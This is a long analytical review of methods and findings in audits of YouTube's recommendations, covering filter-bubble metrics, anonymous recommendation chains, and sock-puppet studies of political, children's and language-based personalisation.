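The slope was 0.000 for all three rules, and the researchers concluded that the sequences became neither more nor less extreme. However, a zero slope only shows that the gap between the two bots' scores stayed steady, which would also happen if both became more extreme at the same rate. Rounding could also hide a change. A slope of 0.0004 would be reported as 0.000, but over 60 videos it adds up to 0.024, which is 30% of the standard deviation of the scores (0.08).

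Researchers can replace the score with a measure of diversity and ask whether it falls over time. Michiels and colleagues (2023), in *How should we measure filter bubbles?*, developed a regression for this purpose and applied it to real readers of two western European news websites. In simplified form, such a regression looks like this:

diversity of a reader's recommendations = starting level + b × time since sign-up + effects of other influences

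A negative b means that recommendations narrow as the account gets older. The other influences matter because real readers, unlike bots, don't visit on a fixed schedule, and the supply of news changes every day. When people sign up on different dates, a regression can compare new and old accounts on the same day, when events such as an election affect both. Michiels and colleagues found that topic variety fell slightly in the first weeks after sign-up, but found no evidence that political variety fell.

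A negative b doesn't by itself show that the recommender caused the narrowing. New readers may settle into habits, which the recommender then follows. Goethals makes this point in *Avoiding the Filter Bubble*, on the website of Froomle, which builds recommenders for publishers. One remedy is to compare personalised recommendations with a list of popular items. According to Albert and colleagues, the 2023 study included such a comparison. The approach would also suit video platforms if there were records of what they offered each viewer.

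### Similarity to a fresh account

A direct way to detect personalisation is to compare an account's recommendations with those of a fresh account at the same moment. A common measure is the overlap coefficient:

overlap = number of videos on both lists ÷ length of the shorter list

The overlap coefficient of two recommendation lists is 1 when one list contains all of the other and 0 when they share no videos. Papadamou calculated it as bots watched more videos, comparing each set of recommendations with those from earlier rounds, which shows when further viewing stops changing the list.

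Lists also differ for reasons unrelated to personalisation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that two accounts that have watched the same videos still get different recommendations. Recommendations change over time too. Roth and colleagues requested the recommendations for each of their seeds 2,000 times over almost two weeks in 2019. Each seed had a stable core of about 24 suggestions, but by the end an average of 58% of that core was new.

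Researchers need at least two fresh accounts to see how much recommendations differ by chance. If two fresh accounts have 60% of their recommendations in common, and a trained account shares 45% with each of them, the trained account differs from each by 55 percentage points. Chance accounts for 40 of those points, and watch history explains only the other 15.

Overlap is also a poor measure of whether the type of content persists. In Roth and colleagues' data, the new suggestions linked categories in almost exactly the same way as the old ones. An account's list of suggestions can change completely from one week to the next while the viewer keeps seeing the same kind of video.

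### Forgetting time

Forgetting time is the number of videos of a new kind that a viewer must watch before recommendations stop reflecting the old kind. The simplest model assumes that the excess share shrinks by the same proportion with every new video:

excess after k videos = starting excess × rᵏ

half-life = log 0.5 ÷ log r

Suppose G makes up 70% of an account's recommendations and its base rate is 10%, so the excess is 60 points. The viewer then stops watching G, and the excess falls by 10% of its current value with each video. It drops to 54 points after one video and 48.6 after two. At this rate (r = 0.9), the excess halves about every 6.6 videos.

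How long forgetting takes depends on the starting point and on what counts as forgotten:

| Starting excess | Half-life | Videos until the excess is 5 points or less | Videos until it is 1 point or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 6.6 videos | 24 | 39 |
| 20 points | 6.6 videos | 14 | 29 |

The excess shrinks at the same rate in both rows, but the forgetting times range from 14 to 39 videos. A half-life is easier to compare between studies, if the excess shrinks at a steady rate. If it drops quickly and then lingers at a low level, no single half-life describes it, and researchers need to show the whole curve.

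Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how long past viewing affects recommendations by switching bots from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. For the sidebar, they looked for the point at which the bots' recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's. This standard is sensible, but the result depends on the number of bots. With more bots, researchers can detect smaller differences, so the effect of past viewing will seem to last longer even if the recommender is the same.

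How long the old history appears to persist also depends on whether a study measures the average political score of the recommendations or the share that match that history. On the homepage, the average score became neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos were still appearing after 90.

### Bubble Escape Potential

Forgetting time measures how long a change takes. Bubble Escape Potential is meant to measure how much a viewer can change at all, but the name now covers two quite different calculations. Feng and colleagues introduced it as the ratio described earlier, which compares simulated explorers with simulated passive viewers and is low in a severe bubble:

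escape potential = categories shown to explorers ÷ categories shown to passive viewers

One of Feng and colleagues' own results raises doubts about what the ratio measures. A recommender that picks items at random ignores behaviour, so it should show explorers and passive viewers equally varied lists and score 1. On film data it scored 1.35, higher than the 1.24 for a recommender that follows the order of people's choices. This is probably because they also set the explorers' activity to the highest level and the passive viewers' to the lowest, so explorers may simply have looked at more pages and come across more categories.

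The score also depends on how strongly the two groups differ. With milder instructions, the two recommenders scored 1.20 and 1.05. Scores are therefore comparable only between recommenders tested with the same simulated people.

*PersonaAct* keeps the name but changes the calculation, and applies it to real short-video platforms. A simulated viewer, trained on the habits of a real person, watches 400 videos. It then reverses its behaviour for another 400, so that it soon leaves videos that it would have watched for a long time, and stays with those that it would have skipped. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the categories shown in the two phases:

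divergence = entropy of the two phases' average mix − average of the two phases' entropies

The divergence runs from 0, when the mix of categories stays the same, to 1, when the phases have no category in common. A high value means that the platform responded strongly to the change. Values in between are harder to interpret. For example, if a feed goes from 75% G and 25% O to 25% G and 75% O, the average mix is half and half and has an entropy of 1 bit, while each phase has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The divergence is the difference, which is only 0.19 even though the two shares have swapped.

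The two versions can also contradict each other. Suppose a platform shows passive viewers only comedy and explorers only music. Each group sees one category, so the ratio is 1, which indicates a severe bubble. The divergence between the two mixes is also 1, but a divergence of 1 means that escape is as easy as possible. The divergence measures only how much the two mixes differ, so it can be high even when a viewer has moved from one bubble into another.

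Small samples make the divergence look larger than it is. Even if nothing about the recommendations changes, two samples of videos will differ by chance, and every difference adds to the score. When each category appears at least a few times, the expected divergence from chance alone is roughly:

0.36 × (number of categories − 1) ÷ number of videos in each phase

With 400 videos per phase, chance alone would produce a divergence of less than 0.01 for 10 categories but about 0.09 for 100. The lowest of the six scores in *PersonaAct* is 0.11, so with fine categories chance could account for much of it. Trends on the platform would raise the score further, because the second phase takes place later than the first. *PersonaAct* reports no divergence score for a viewer whose behaviour stayed the same. That score would show how far the mix of categories drifts between phases anyway, and only divergence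 above it would be a response to the viewer.

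## Do YouTube's recommendation chains stay on topic when the viewer has no history?

The early evidence about YouTube dates mostly from 2018 to 2020. In 2018 Zeynep Tufekci, a professor at the University of North Carolina, argued in *The New York Times* that YouTube recommended ever more extreme videos to keep people watching. Researchers began to test such claims by starting from a chosen seed video and following a chain of recommendations. They often did this as anonymous visitors, partly because records of what YouTube recommends to real people are hard to get. Their results show which videos YouTube's recommendations linked around 2019 for a viewer with no history.

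### The neighbourhood of a video

Roth and colleagues began with 684 seed videos in 2019. About half were popular videos found through Reddit and Wikipedia, and the rest came from political parties or tweets about that year's European Parliament elections. From each seed, the team mapped the network of recommendations up to three steps away, using internet addresses around Paris.

The paths in these networks often led to the same videos. With 24 suggestions per video and no overlap, a seed would lead to nearly 14,000 videos at the third step, but the average was about 2,800. Of the videos that entered a seed's core over two weeks, nearly four in five had already been in the network, two or three steps from the seed.

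The more views a seed had, the fewer videos its network tended to contain (correlation −0.44), though a 20-step random walk through that network tended to visit a greater variety of individual videos (+0.36). Roth and colleagues conclude that potential bubbles form around YouTube's most popular videos. They suggest that each viewing gives YouTube more information about which videos belong together, so recommendations around a popular video become more focused.

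Topic may explain part of this pattern. The seeds from Wikipedia had a median of 91 million views, and music was their largest category. The seeds from French political parties had a median of 33,000 views and were nearly all about politics. Because popular and unpopular seeds also differed in topic, a simple correlation cannot separate the effect of popularity from that of topic.

The networks gave little evidence that YouTube pushed anonymous viewers towards its fringes. Recommendations tended to lead to videos with about as many views as the current one, especially among the most popular videos. They also tended to lead to videos with a higher ratio of likes to dislikes.

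### Which topics hold a viewer

Huang and Yang used the "up next" recommendations in the same 2019 data to calculate the chance that a recommended video was in the same category as the one before it. This chance varied widely between categories. The table also gives the mean run length that each chance implies and each category's share of Huang and Yang's steady state.

| Category | Chance that "up next" stays in the category | Mean run | Long-run share |
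|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 97% | 33 videos | 14.9% |
| Sport | 96% | 25 videos | 8.8% |
| Music | 88% | 8 videos | 27.2% |
| Games | 76% | 4 videos | 3.6% |
| People and blogs | 21% | 1.3 videos | 4.7% |
| Film | 20% | 1.3 videos | 2.7% |
| Nonprofits and activism | 12% | 1.1 videos | 0.7% |
| Travel | 5% | 1.1 videos | 0.5% |

Someone who left autoplay on after a car video would probably have kept seeing car videos for a long time. Each had a 97% chance of leading to another, so more than half of such chains would contain only car videos for the next 20 videos. A travel video almost always led to a different topic, but travel made up less than 2% of the sample, so even a 5% chance of another travel video is more than double travel's share.

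Nearly all of the 1.7 million pairs behind these percentages come from about 89,000 videos, because Roth and colleagues' program requested suggestions for each video roughly 20 times. Estimates for rare categories therefore depend on far fewer videos than the total suggests. If Huang and Yang resampled individual pairs to find their margins of error, those margins are too narrow, because repeated requests for the same video are not independent observations.

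Huang and Yang, who were mainly interested in news, argue that YouTube's recommendations could draw people away from it, because entertainment was six times as likely to follow news as news was to follow entertainment. Part of this difference reflects how common entertainment is. Its long-run share is about three times that of news, so even if equal numbers of viewers moved in each direction, the chance of leaving news for entertainment would be about three times the chance of the reverse. The remaining factor of two is better evidence of a pull away from news, but it depends on labels that are mostly chosen by uploaders, and a comedian's monologue about the day's politics may well be labelled entertainment.

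### Why the long-run forecast puts so many viewers on cars

In the Markov chain's steady state, about one recommendation in seven would be for a car video, although car videos made up less than 2% of the sample. Neither number shows how common car videos are on YouTube as a whole, because the researchers chose half of the seed videos for their connection with an election. But the gap shows that a small detail in the data can have a large effect on a Markov chain's long-run forecast.

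Cars reach 15% because chains rarely leave the category. With a 3% chance of leaving at each step, only about one in 190 recommendations from other categories needs to lead to a car video to maintain that share. The forecast is very sensitive to the chance of staying. With everything else unchanged, cars would make up about 10% of the steady state if that chance were 95% instead of 97%, and 34% if it were 99%. A few unusual car videos among the seeds could change the forecast by that much.

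Huang and Yang's check shows the same instability. They merged cars, sport, pets and travel into one group because these categories were rare in the sample. The four categories' separate long-run shares add up to 25%, but the merged group's share is only 9.4%. The researchers directly observed the chance of staying on a topic for one more step, at least near their seeds. But calculating the long-run share requires applying that chance repeatedly, far beyond the three steps for which they had data.

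### Walks that start from an incel video

Measuring broad categories such as sport could miss chains that stay on a smaller, more worrying topic. In *How over is it?*, Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) looked for incel-related videos in recommendations collected without any watch history between September 20 and November 1, 2019. They built one network from about 6,500 videos shared in incel-related communities on Reddit, and a control network from about 5,800 videos shared anywhere on Reddit. They counted a video as incel-related if its transcript contained at least one term from the community's vocabulary and its comments contained at least three. This rule can include a harmless video that attracted hostile comments.

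The team then simulated viewers who picked recommendations at random for five steps, with 1,000 walks for each type of starting video in each network. Of the walks that began on an incel-related video, 43.4% reached at least one more in the first network and 36.5% did in the control network. For walks that began on other videos, the figures were 10.8% and 6.3%. Starting on an incel-related video thus made a viewer four to six times as likely to reach one later. However, the share of incel-related videos fell as these walks went on, and Papadamou and colleagues conclude that an anonymous viewer who browses casually is unlikely to end up in a region dominated by such videos.

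The contrast between the two starting points is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. In the first network, about 20% of the links from incel-related videos led to another incel-related video, compared with 3% of the links from other videos. A walk with those odds would meet an incel-related video within five steps about 29% of the time, well below the reported 43.4%. The same calculation for the control network gives 16% instead of 36.5%. Some difference is normal because averaging over links is different from averaging over videos, but the paper does not explain a gap this large.

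The team's measure of persistence after several incel-related videos in a row has more serious problems. In the first network, the reported chance that the next video is incel-related rises from 4.1% after one such video to 30.1% after five. In the control network, it rises from 2.1% to 17.7%. Because these networks are fixed, the rise reflects the sorting of walks described earlier. It does not show that YouTube responds to viewers by recommending these videos more and more often to people who keep watching them, as Papadamou and colleagues infer.

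The figures also don't fit the method. At the reported rates, about four of 1,000 walks would contain three incel-related videos in a row, and almost certainly none would contain five. The 30.1% must therefore come from a calculation that the paper does not describe, or from almost no data.

### The dispute over extreme channels

The best-known argument of this period was about whether YouTube led people to the far right. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) sorted political channels into three communities. The "intellectual dark web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects. The "alt-lite" consists of right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but often entertain related ideas, and the "alt-right" is openly white supremacist. The researchers added a group of large media channels for comparison.

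Between May and July 2019, they collected more than two million video recommendations and about 10,000 channel recommendations, which YouTube listed on channels' pages at the time. They simulated 10,000 five-step random walks from each group. The table shows the approximate share of walks that reached the destination.

| Walk | Through channel recommendations | Through video recommendations |
|---|---|---|
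| Alt-lite to alt-right | 4% | 0.05% |
| Intellectual dark web to alt-lite | 25% | 7% |
| Large media to intellectual dark web | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Large media to alt-lite | Just under 1% | 1.5% |

A simulated walk from the alt-lite reached the alt-right about once in 25 attempts through channel recommendations, but only about once in 2,000 through video recommendations. The video figure is probably still too high, because over three quarters of the video recommendations led to channels outside the study, and the simulated viewer could not follow them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore give more weight to the channel results, where walks could leave the studied channels and end there. But the video results matter more for recommendation chains, even if their exact values are uncertain, because autoplay takes viewers from video to video.

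Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They labelled 816 political channels and collected the recommendations that YouTube showed beside their videos to an anonymous visitor. They couldn't see how many people each recommendation reached, so they estimated it:

impressions from A to B = views of A × 10 × share of A's recommendations that go to B

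The 10 stands for the top ten recommendations beside each video. By this estimate, traffic flowed from small independent channels, on both the left and the right, to mainstream media. Viewers of conspiracy channels received 5.5 million more recommendations for "partisan right" channels, which include Fox News, than viewers of those channels received for conspiracy channels. YouTube almost never recommended white nationalist or conspiracy channels, even beside videos from channels of the same kind.

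Ledwich and Zaitsev tested four claims and found partial support for only one, that viewers of radical content are recommended more of it. Recommendations did favour the category of the current video, but mainly in the large categories. For example, 51% of recommendations from centre-left mainstream channels went to other channels of that kind. Without a base rate, it is hard to tell how much of this comes from matching the current video's category and how much from the popularity of mainstream news.

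*Algorithmic Extremism* goes further and says that YouTube actively discourages viewers from visiting extremist content. The data can't establish this, because a system that merely favoured popular videos would also send traffic from small channels to large ones. Ledwich and Zaitsev would have needed to compare YouTube's recommendations with what popularity alone would produce. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) describes the results of *Algorithmic Extremism* as suggesting a decline in rabbit holes, but the results can't support this because Ledwich and Zaitsev did not compare YouTube with an earlier version of itself.

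The two teams largely agree about video recommendations, which both found seldom led an anonymous viewer to the far right. They differ mostly over the evidence from comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also analysed more than 72 million comments and found that people moved over the years from milder channels to more extreme ones. Of the people who commented lightly on alt-right channels in 2018, 23.3% had earlier commented only on alt-lite channels, and 7.6% only on the intellectual dark web. Fewer than 6% came from the large media channels.

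Ledwich and Zaitsev object that very few viewers comment, and that those who do may be trolling or disagreeing. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had partly anticipated this by reading 900 randomly chosen comments, of which only five criticised the video. But their percentages are shares of the alt-right's audience, so they don't measure what share of the alt-lite's much larger audience moved to the alt-right, which could be small. Comments also don't show whether someone found a channel by following a recommendation, searching for it, or hearing about it from a guest on another show.

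### What anonymous chains leave out

Critics attacked *Algorithmic Extremism* as soon as it appeared, mainly because it used anonymous recommendations. Quartz reported that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, considered the study's whole design flawed for this reason, and that Tufekci ridiculed studying recommendations without logging in. According to CJR's *The YouTube ‘radicalization engine’ debate continues* (2020), Ledwich replied that much of the research supporting the radicalisation theory also used anonymous data. He was right, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the results could be completely different with personalisation.

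Ledwich and Zaitsev also argued that YouTube was unlikely to treat anonymous and logged-in viewers very differently, citing a paper by YouTube's engineers. In *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, McCann points out that the engineers' paper describes recommendations that take a viewer's watch history into account. McCann considers Ledwich and Zaitsev's findings valuable but would apply them only to people who are new to YouTube. Ledwich and Zaitsev themselves mention noticing that recommendations become more closely tailored with each video watched.

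YouTube's system could lead an anonymous visitor to increasingly radical videos if it connected mild videos to harsher ones, and those to harsher ones still. Tubefilter's (2019) criticism went too far in claiming that this was impossible. Anonymous chains are a good way to look for such paths, and few appeared in the video recommendations in 2019.

Anonymous recommendation chains can't show any effect of the viewer's own history, because YouTube treats the viewer as a new visitor at every step. For example, a 20-step chain can't show whether the twentieth recommendation would have been different for someone who had watched the previous 19 videos.

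We also can't guess whether watch history would make chains stay on topic for longer or shorter, because the effect could differ between viewers. Someone who has watched gardening videos for years and opens one political clip may see gardening in the sidebar, and would then leave politics sooner than an anonymous chain suggests. Someone who has just watched fifty political clips may be offered more politics even beside a music video, and would stay on the topic longer. An average over anonymous chains would include neither effect.

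## How quickly and how strongly does YouTube respond to what an account has watched?

To study the effect of watch history, researchers usually train a sock puppet by having it watch many videos of one kind, and then record what YouTube recommends. The main experiments of this type, which date from 2020 to 2022, found that YouTube adapted to a new account within minutes, and that the homepage changed a great deal but still included other kinds of video.

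### The first three videos

Le Merrer and colleagues ran bots on YouTube between February 18 and March 22, 2022. Some bots watched 20 videos from a popular children's channel, for about five minutes each, while control bots watched random videos from the homepage. Before and after every video, the bots scrolled down the homepage and collected about 300 recommendations. The team then looked up each recommended video on YouTube Kids, YouTube's service for children, where videos carry an age label. They counted videos that weren't available there as adult videos.

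Children's videos made up about 6% of the homepage at the start and about 58% once the bots had watched children's channels. Preschool videos alone rose from 2% to 45%. Nearly all of this change came within the first three videos, or about 15 minutes of viewing. The control bots' homepages kept their original mix.

The homepage changed this quickly partly because the accounts were new. Three videos made up each account's whole watch history but would be a tiny part of the history of someone who has used YouTube for years, so the experiment can't show how fast an established viewer's homepage would change.

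The other 17 videos had little or no further effect. In the ten-video model, a viewer who watched only children's videos would soon be offered nothing else, but about 42% of the videos on these bots' homepages were still for adults. The model can reproduce that mixture if the recommender draws about 44% of its recommendations from what a new account would get. At that share, any excess of children's videos would halve about every seven videos, compared with about every 37 when one recommendation in ten is random. This estimate may understate the feedback loop, because few people scroll through 300 recommendations and the first few may match a viewer's history more closely.

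The result shows a strong response to history, but it doesn't directly show a narrower range of videos. When videos are labelled only as adult or children's, entropy rises from 0.34 to 0.98 bits because the mixture becomes more even. "Adult" covers almost everything on YouTube, from cookery to chess, so replacing half of it with nursery rhymes probably did narrow the range. Researchers would need finer labels to measure by how much.

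### A weaker response to alt-right channels

Le Merrer and colleagues also sent bots on 5,438 shorter walks. Each bot started with a video from a children's, alt-right, alt-lite, intellectual dark web or large media channel, then let autoplay choose until it had watched five videos. The team compared each bot's homepage with the average homepage of new bots, and counted a bot as having left the mainstream if the similarity fell below a threshold.

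Almost every bot that started on a children's channel left the mainstream after one video. About 45% of the bots that started on The Golden One, an alt-right channel, had left after two videos, a smaller share than among bots that started with a random video from the homepage.

Le Merrer and colleagues suggest that autoplay may avoid extreme videos and so lead these bots back to ordinary ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the homepages of bots that started on alt-right channels tended to stay mainstream after the first video, before autoplay had chosen anything. The homepage itself must have responded weakly to that video. YouTube may have deliberately held back alt-right videos, or it may have had less data on who watches them. The Golden One's videos had 12 million views in total, while those of Ryan's World, the largest children's channel in the study, had 49 billion.

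Leaving the mainstream measures only personalisation. A homepage with a wide variety of videos that new accounts don't usually get would count as having left the mainstream, so the measure can't show that recommendations became narrower or more extreme.

The team also used software to sort the walks into three groups based only on their recommendations. The groups largely matched children's, media and right-wing channels, and Le Merrer and colleagues interpret the last group as one large rabbit hole spanning the three right-wing communities. But homepages that stay close to a new account's homepage will also resemble each other, so some of the similarity among right-wing walks may come from YouTube responding weakly to them rather than recommending from a shared set of right-wing videos.

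### How closely the homepage matches a viewer's politics

The largest experiment with trained bots, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), tested whether recommendations match a user's political leaning. Each of 100,000 bots was assigned a leaning (very left, left, centrist, right or very right) and trained by watching 100 videos of that leaning for 30 seconds each. The bots were not logged in to Google accounts, so YouTube had to recognise them by their cookies. The study's first version, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), has the same number of training views, 9,930,110, so the data date from early 2022 at the latest.

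The researchers calculated each video's political slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

R is the number of well-known right-wing figures those people followed, and L is the number of left-wing ones. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and the researchers divided it into five equal bands.

They then related the slant of the training videos to the slant of the homepage. A slope of 1 would mean that recommendations leaned as far as the training videos did, and a slope of 0 would mean that training made no difference. The slope was 0.58 for the first recommendation and 0.36 for the first eight, which is about how many a viewer sees without scrolling. A bot trained on videos with a slant of +0.8 would get a first recommendation about 0.46 further right, on average, than a bot trained on videos with a slant of 0.

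The first recommendation was also very right 65.5% of the time for very-right bots, and also very left 58.0% of the time for very-left bots. Across the first eight recommendations, these shares fell to 48.0% and 33.6%. The next table shows the leaning of the first recommendation, with each side's two bands combined. Some of its values are 100% minus the shares that Haroon and colleagues report.

| Training videos | Left or very left | Centre | Right or very right |
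|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Centre | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Very right | 8% | 10% | 82% |

Haroon and colleagues conclude that very-right viewers get the highest share of recommendations that match their politics. The raw shares support this, but even the centrist bots got far more right-leaning recommendations than left-leaning ones. Compared with those bots, very-left training raised the share of left-leaning first recommendations by about 50 percentage points, while very-right training raised the share of right-leaning ones by about 37. YouTube's first recommendation therefore responded more strongly to a left-wing history, and right-wing viewers got more matching recommendations because the share of right-leaning videos was higher to begin with. Across the first eight recommendations, however, Haroon and colleagues found that very-right bots differed more from the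 centrist ones.

The political range of recommendations narrowed too. The entropy of the first recommendation across the five political bands was about 1.5 bits for very-right bots and 1.8 for very-left bots, compared with 2.0 to 2.2 for centrist bots. This doesn't measure the range of topics, because slant is based on a video's audience rather than its subject. For example, a comedy sketch that conservatives often share counts as right-wing.

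Congenial recommendations also came from channels a bot hadn't watched. The team trained over 30 extra bots only on MSNBC and as many only on Fox News. Nearly every first recommendation had the same leaning as the channel the bot had watched, but only 23 of the 184 homepage recommendations to the MSNBC bots came from MSNBC, and only 21 of the 176 to the Fox bots came from Fox.

Another set of bots watched 40% very-left, 20% centrist and 40% very-right videos, and got recommendations that leaned heavily to the right. Haroon and colleagues infer that very-right videos influence YouTube's recommendations more than very-left ones do. But the centrist bots' homepages also leaned right, so YouTube may have favored right-leaning videos regardless of what an account had watched.

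All these numbers probably overstate the match for a typical person. The training videos came from politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists, so they gave YouTube an unusually clear political signal. Most people also watch videos about other things, such as music, sport or appliance repair.

### What happens along the "up next" trail

After recording the homepage, each bot started from a random training video and followed "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. For very-right bots, the share of very-right recommendations was 1.7 times its starting level after one step and about 1.4 times after 20. This looks more like a jump followed by a partial fall than the increase deeper in the trail that Haroon and colleagues describe. For very-left bots, the share of very-left recommendations stayed roughly stable.

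Recommendations hardly became more extreme. Over the trail of recommendations, the average slant of very-right videos shown to very-right bots moved from +0.77 to +0.79, and that of very-left videos shown to very-left bots moved from −0.75 to −0.79. Both changes are statistically significant, but Haroon and colleagues consider them too small to matter much. In the 2022 version of their paper, they wrote that YouTube directed users to increasingly radical content.

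However, this test could miss an important kind of rabbit hole, because for each group of bots it followed only the videos in that group's own band. If a centrist bot began to get very-right videos, those videos would be left out of the average for centrist videos, which could stay the same. The result shows that very-right videos didn't become much more extreme, but it can't rule out that moderate viewers moved from one band to another.

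The team also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled. They call these channels problematic, although the labels range from QAnon and white identitarian to socialist and religious conservative. The share of recommendations from these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to a peak of 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. The decline may be an artefact of the labelling, which covered 37.9% of the channels recommended at the first step but only 21.6% at the last, as the trail led to less familiar channels.

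About 36% of the bots got at least one recommendation from these channels, including 40% of very-right bots and 32% of centrist ones. This is much higher than the maximum of 2.5% because the chance of getting at least one grows with every step. The gap between the groups is small. Over the whole trail, these channels made up 1.4% of recommendations to very-right bots and 1.0% to centrist bots.

These totals don't fit the step-by-step shares. The five groups' combined counts imply an average of 1.1%, which is impossible if the share started at 1.2% and stayed above that level. The two sets of figures may count recommendations differently. Either way, some bots got several of these recommendations and most got none. If the roughly 90,000 recommendations had been distributed at random among 100,000 bots, about 59% of the bots would have received at least one, but only 36% did. This clustering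 would be expected if recommendations tend to stay with one type of content, even if they don't become more extreme.

### Real accounts that follow fixed rules

A bot that has watched 100 videos is still a poor substitute for a person with ten years of viewing history, so Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) used real accounts in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*. In the fall of 2020, they recruited 1,639 YouTube users in the United States, who installed a browser plug-in and logged in as usual. Each user started from one of 24 randomly assigned videos. Some then clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking on the second. With a fixed rule, the recommendations could still reflect the person's viewing history but not their choices during the session.

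Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants when they chose videos for themselves, but not when they followed fixed rules. In both groups, the leaning of the current video strongly predicted the leaning of the next recommendations. The effect of earlier videos faded quickly, and the two most recent videos mattered most.

Brown and colleagues call this a "content rabbit hole", but it is a case of persistence, since the content doesn't have to become more extreme. They found that the political range of recommendations narrowed as participants continued. The recommendations also moved towards moderately conservative content, whether or not the participant was a Republican, rather than towards the extremes of each person's own side.

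The two experiments measured different parts of YouTube, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Haroon and colleagues found the strongest match on the homepage, which relies mainly on an account's history. Brown and colleagues found no partisan difference under fixed rules, but they recorded what YouTube suggested after a video the participant hadn't chosen. A conservative who opens a randomly assigned gaming video may get much the same suggestions as a liberal and still have a conservative homepage.

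The team's 2022 working paper had a slightly different result. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes that version, in which 527 people followed fixed rules for 20 steps. The difference between the recommendations liberals and conservatives got was statistically significant but very small. Fourteen people, or about 3%, ended up with recommendations that were both narrow and more extreme than 95% of all recommendations in the study. That threshold is relative, so some recommendations would exceed it even if none were extreme by ordinary standards. Still, 3% of YouTube's audience would be many millions of people, and looking only at the average could easily miss them.

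### Earlier audits of misinformation

Researchers had already used bots with watch histories to study misinformation. Le Merrer and colleagues report that in 2020, Hussein and colleagues had people label videos as promoting a false claim, debunking it or neutral. These labels distinguish a video's viewpoint from its topic. If someone watches a video claiming the moon landing was faked and YouTube then recommends an astronomer's rebuttal, the topic is the same but the viewpoint is the opposite.

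Papadamou and colleagues (2022) studied how watch history affects recommendations of pseudoscience, and Haroon and colleagues based their 30-second viewing time on that study. Podrouzek, Gavornik and Bielikova (2022) had bots watch misinformation to see how fast a filter bubble would form, and then watch debunking videos to see whether it would burst.

*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* reports that such audits found less misinformation in recommendations about COVID-19 vaccines than about other topics, and attributes this to YouTube's measures against vaccine misinformation. If so, how strongly YouTube responds to a watch history depends partly on its policy on the subject, and a result for one conspiracy theory may not apply to another.

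### Language in Kyrgyzstan

Newer studies look beyond American politics. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) investigated whether YouTube encourages children in Kyrgyzstan to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz, as parents there worry. The team chose its videos using search terms collected in May 2023 and submitted the paper in May 2025, so the bots ran sometime between those dates.

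In Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, new bot accounts got about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones on the homepage. Other bots first watched ten videos for either children or adults, in either Kyrgyz or Russian. They then browsed for eight steps, each time picking a recommendation or returning to the homepage. The researchers recorded the top six recommendations at each step, and local students labelled the videos' languages by hand.

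Watch history had a lasting effect on the language of recommendations in three of the four groups of bots. Bots that had watched Russian children's videos continued to get mostly Russian ones at all eight steps, and both groups trained on adult videos also kept getting videos in the language they had watched. Bots that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos got mostly Kyrgyz videos at first, but the odds of a Kyrgyz recommendation fell by two thirds between the first step and the last, which would, for example, reduce a share of 50% to 25%. By the end, English videos and videos without words were both more common than Kyrgyz ones.

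A shortage of videos doesn't explain this, since just two channels offered more than 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz content for children. The recommender may have learned which videos the same children tend to watch. During the team's earlier fieldwork, 70 of the 74 videos that children watched were in Russian, so even a child who likes Kyrgyz cartoons probably watches many Russian videos too. But if that were the reason, we would expect Russian videos to take over, rather than English and wordless ones.

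Escher and colleagues also found that these bots got fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts did. This comparison is less reliable, because the new accounts saw only the homepage, while the trained bots also saw suggestions beside videos. The bots' histories also changed as they browsed. When a bot followed a recommendation to an English cartoon, that cartoon became part of its history and could lead YouTube to recommend more English videos, so the share of English recommendations could grow from a small start.

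The study is evidence that a strong interest does not always create a filter bubble. Ten videos were enough to keep recommendations in Russian, but ten Kyrgyz children's videos did not keep them in Kyrgyz. When a bot watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults before the children's ones, as if a parent had used the same device, Kyrgyz recommendations remained more common than Russian or English ones throughout.

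### Other recent audits

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, tested more ordinary interests in *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026). Its analysts created three Google accounts for imaginary American men aged 29 or 30. One account watched videos about cryptocurrency, one watched videos about the game Minecraft and one watched male stand-up comedians. Each account watched and liked at least 150 videos, then replayed the whole list three times. Software recorded the accounts' homepages every 15 minutes for two weeks. ISD does not give the dates.

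Between about half and two thirds of the recommendations were on the chosen interest or a closely related one. (ISD's summary gives a top figure of 62%, but its main text gives 68% for the gaming account.) This is close to the 58% that Le Merrer and colleagues measured in 2022, even though ISD's accounts were logged in, had liked every video and had a far longer history. The two studies used different labels, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it suggests that a large share of YouTube's homepage goes to other content, however clearly a viewer signals a single interest.

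ISD had no control account, so the increase over the base rate is unknown. News and politics made up 3 to 8% of recommendations and came from both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. The accounts had given YouTube no political preference to match, so this mix isn't evidence against congenial recommendations. ISD also found little extremist content.

Recommendations might also narrow in emotional tone. *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, a January 2025 paper whose title summarizes its result, used bots that engaged with videos according to an assigned emotional preference and compared them with control bots. It also compared recommendations that draw on watch history with those that depend only on the current video.

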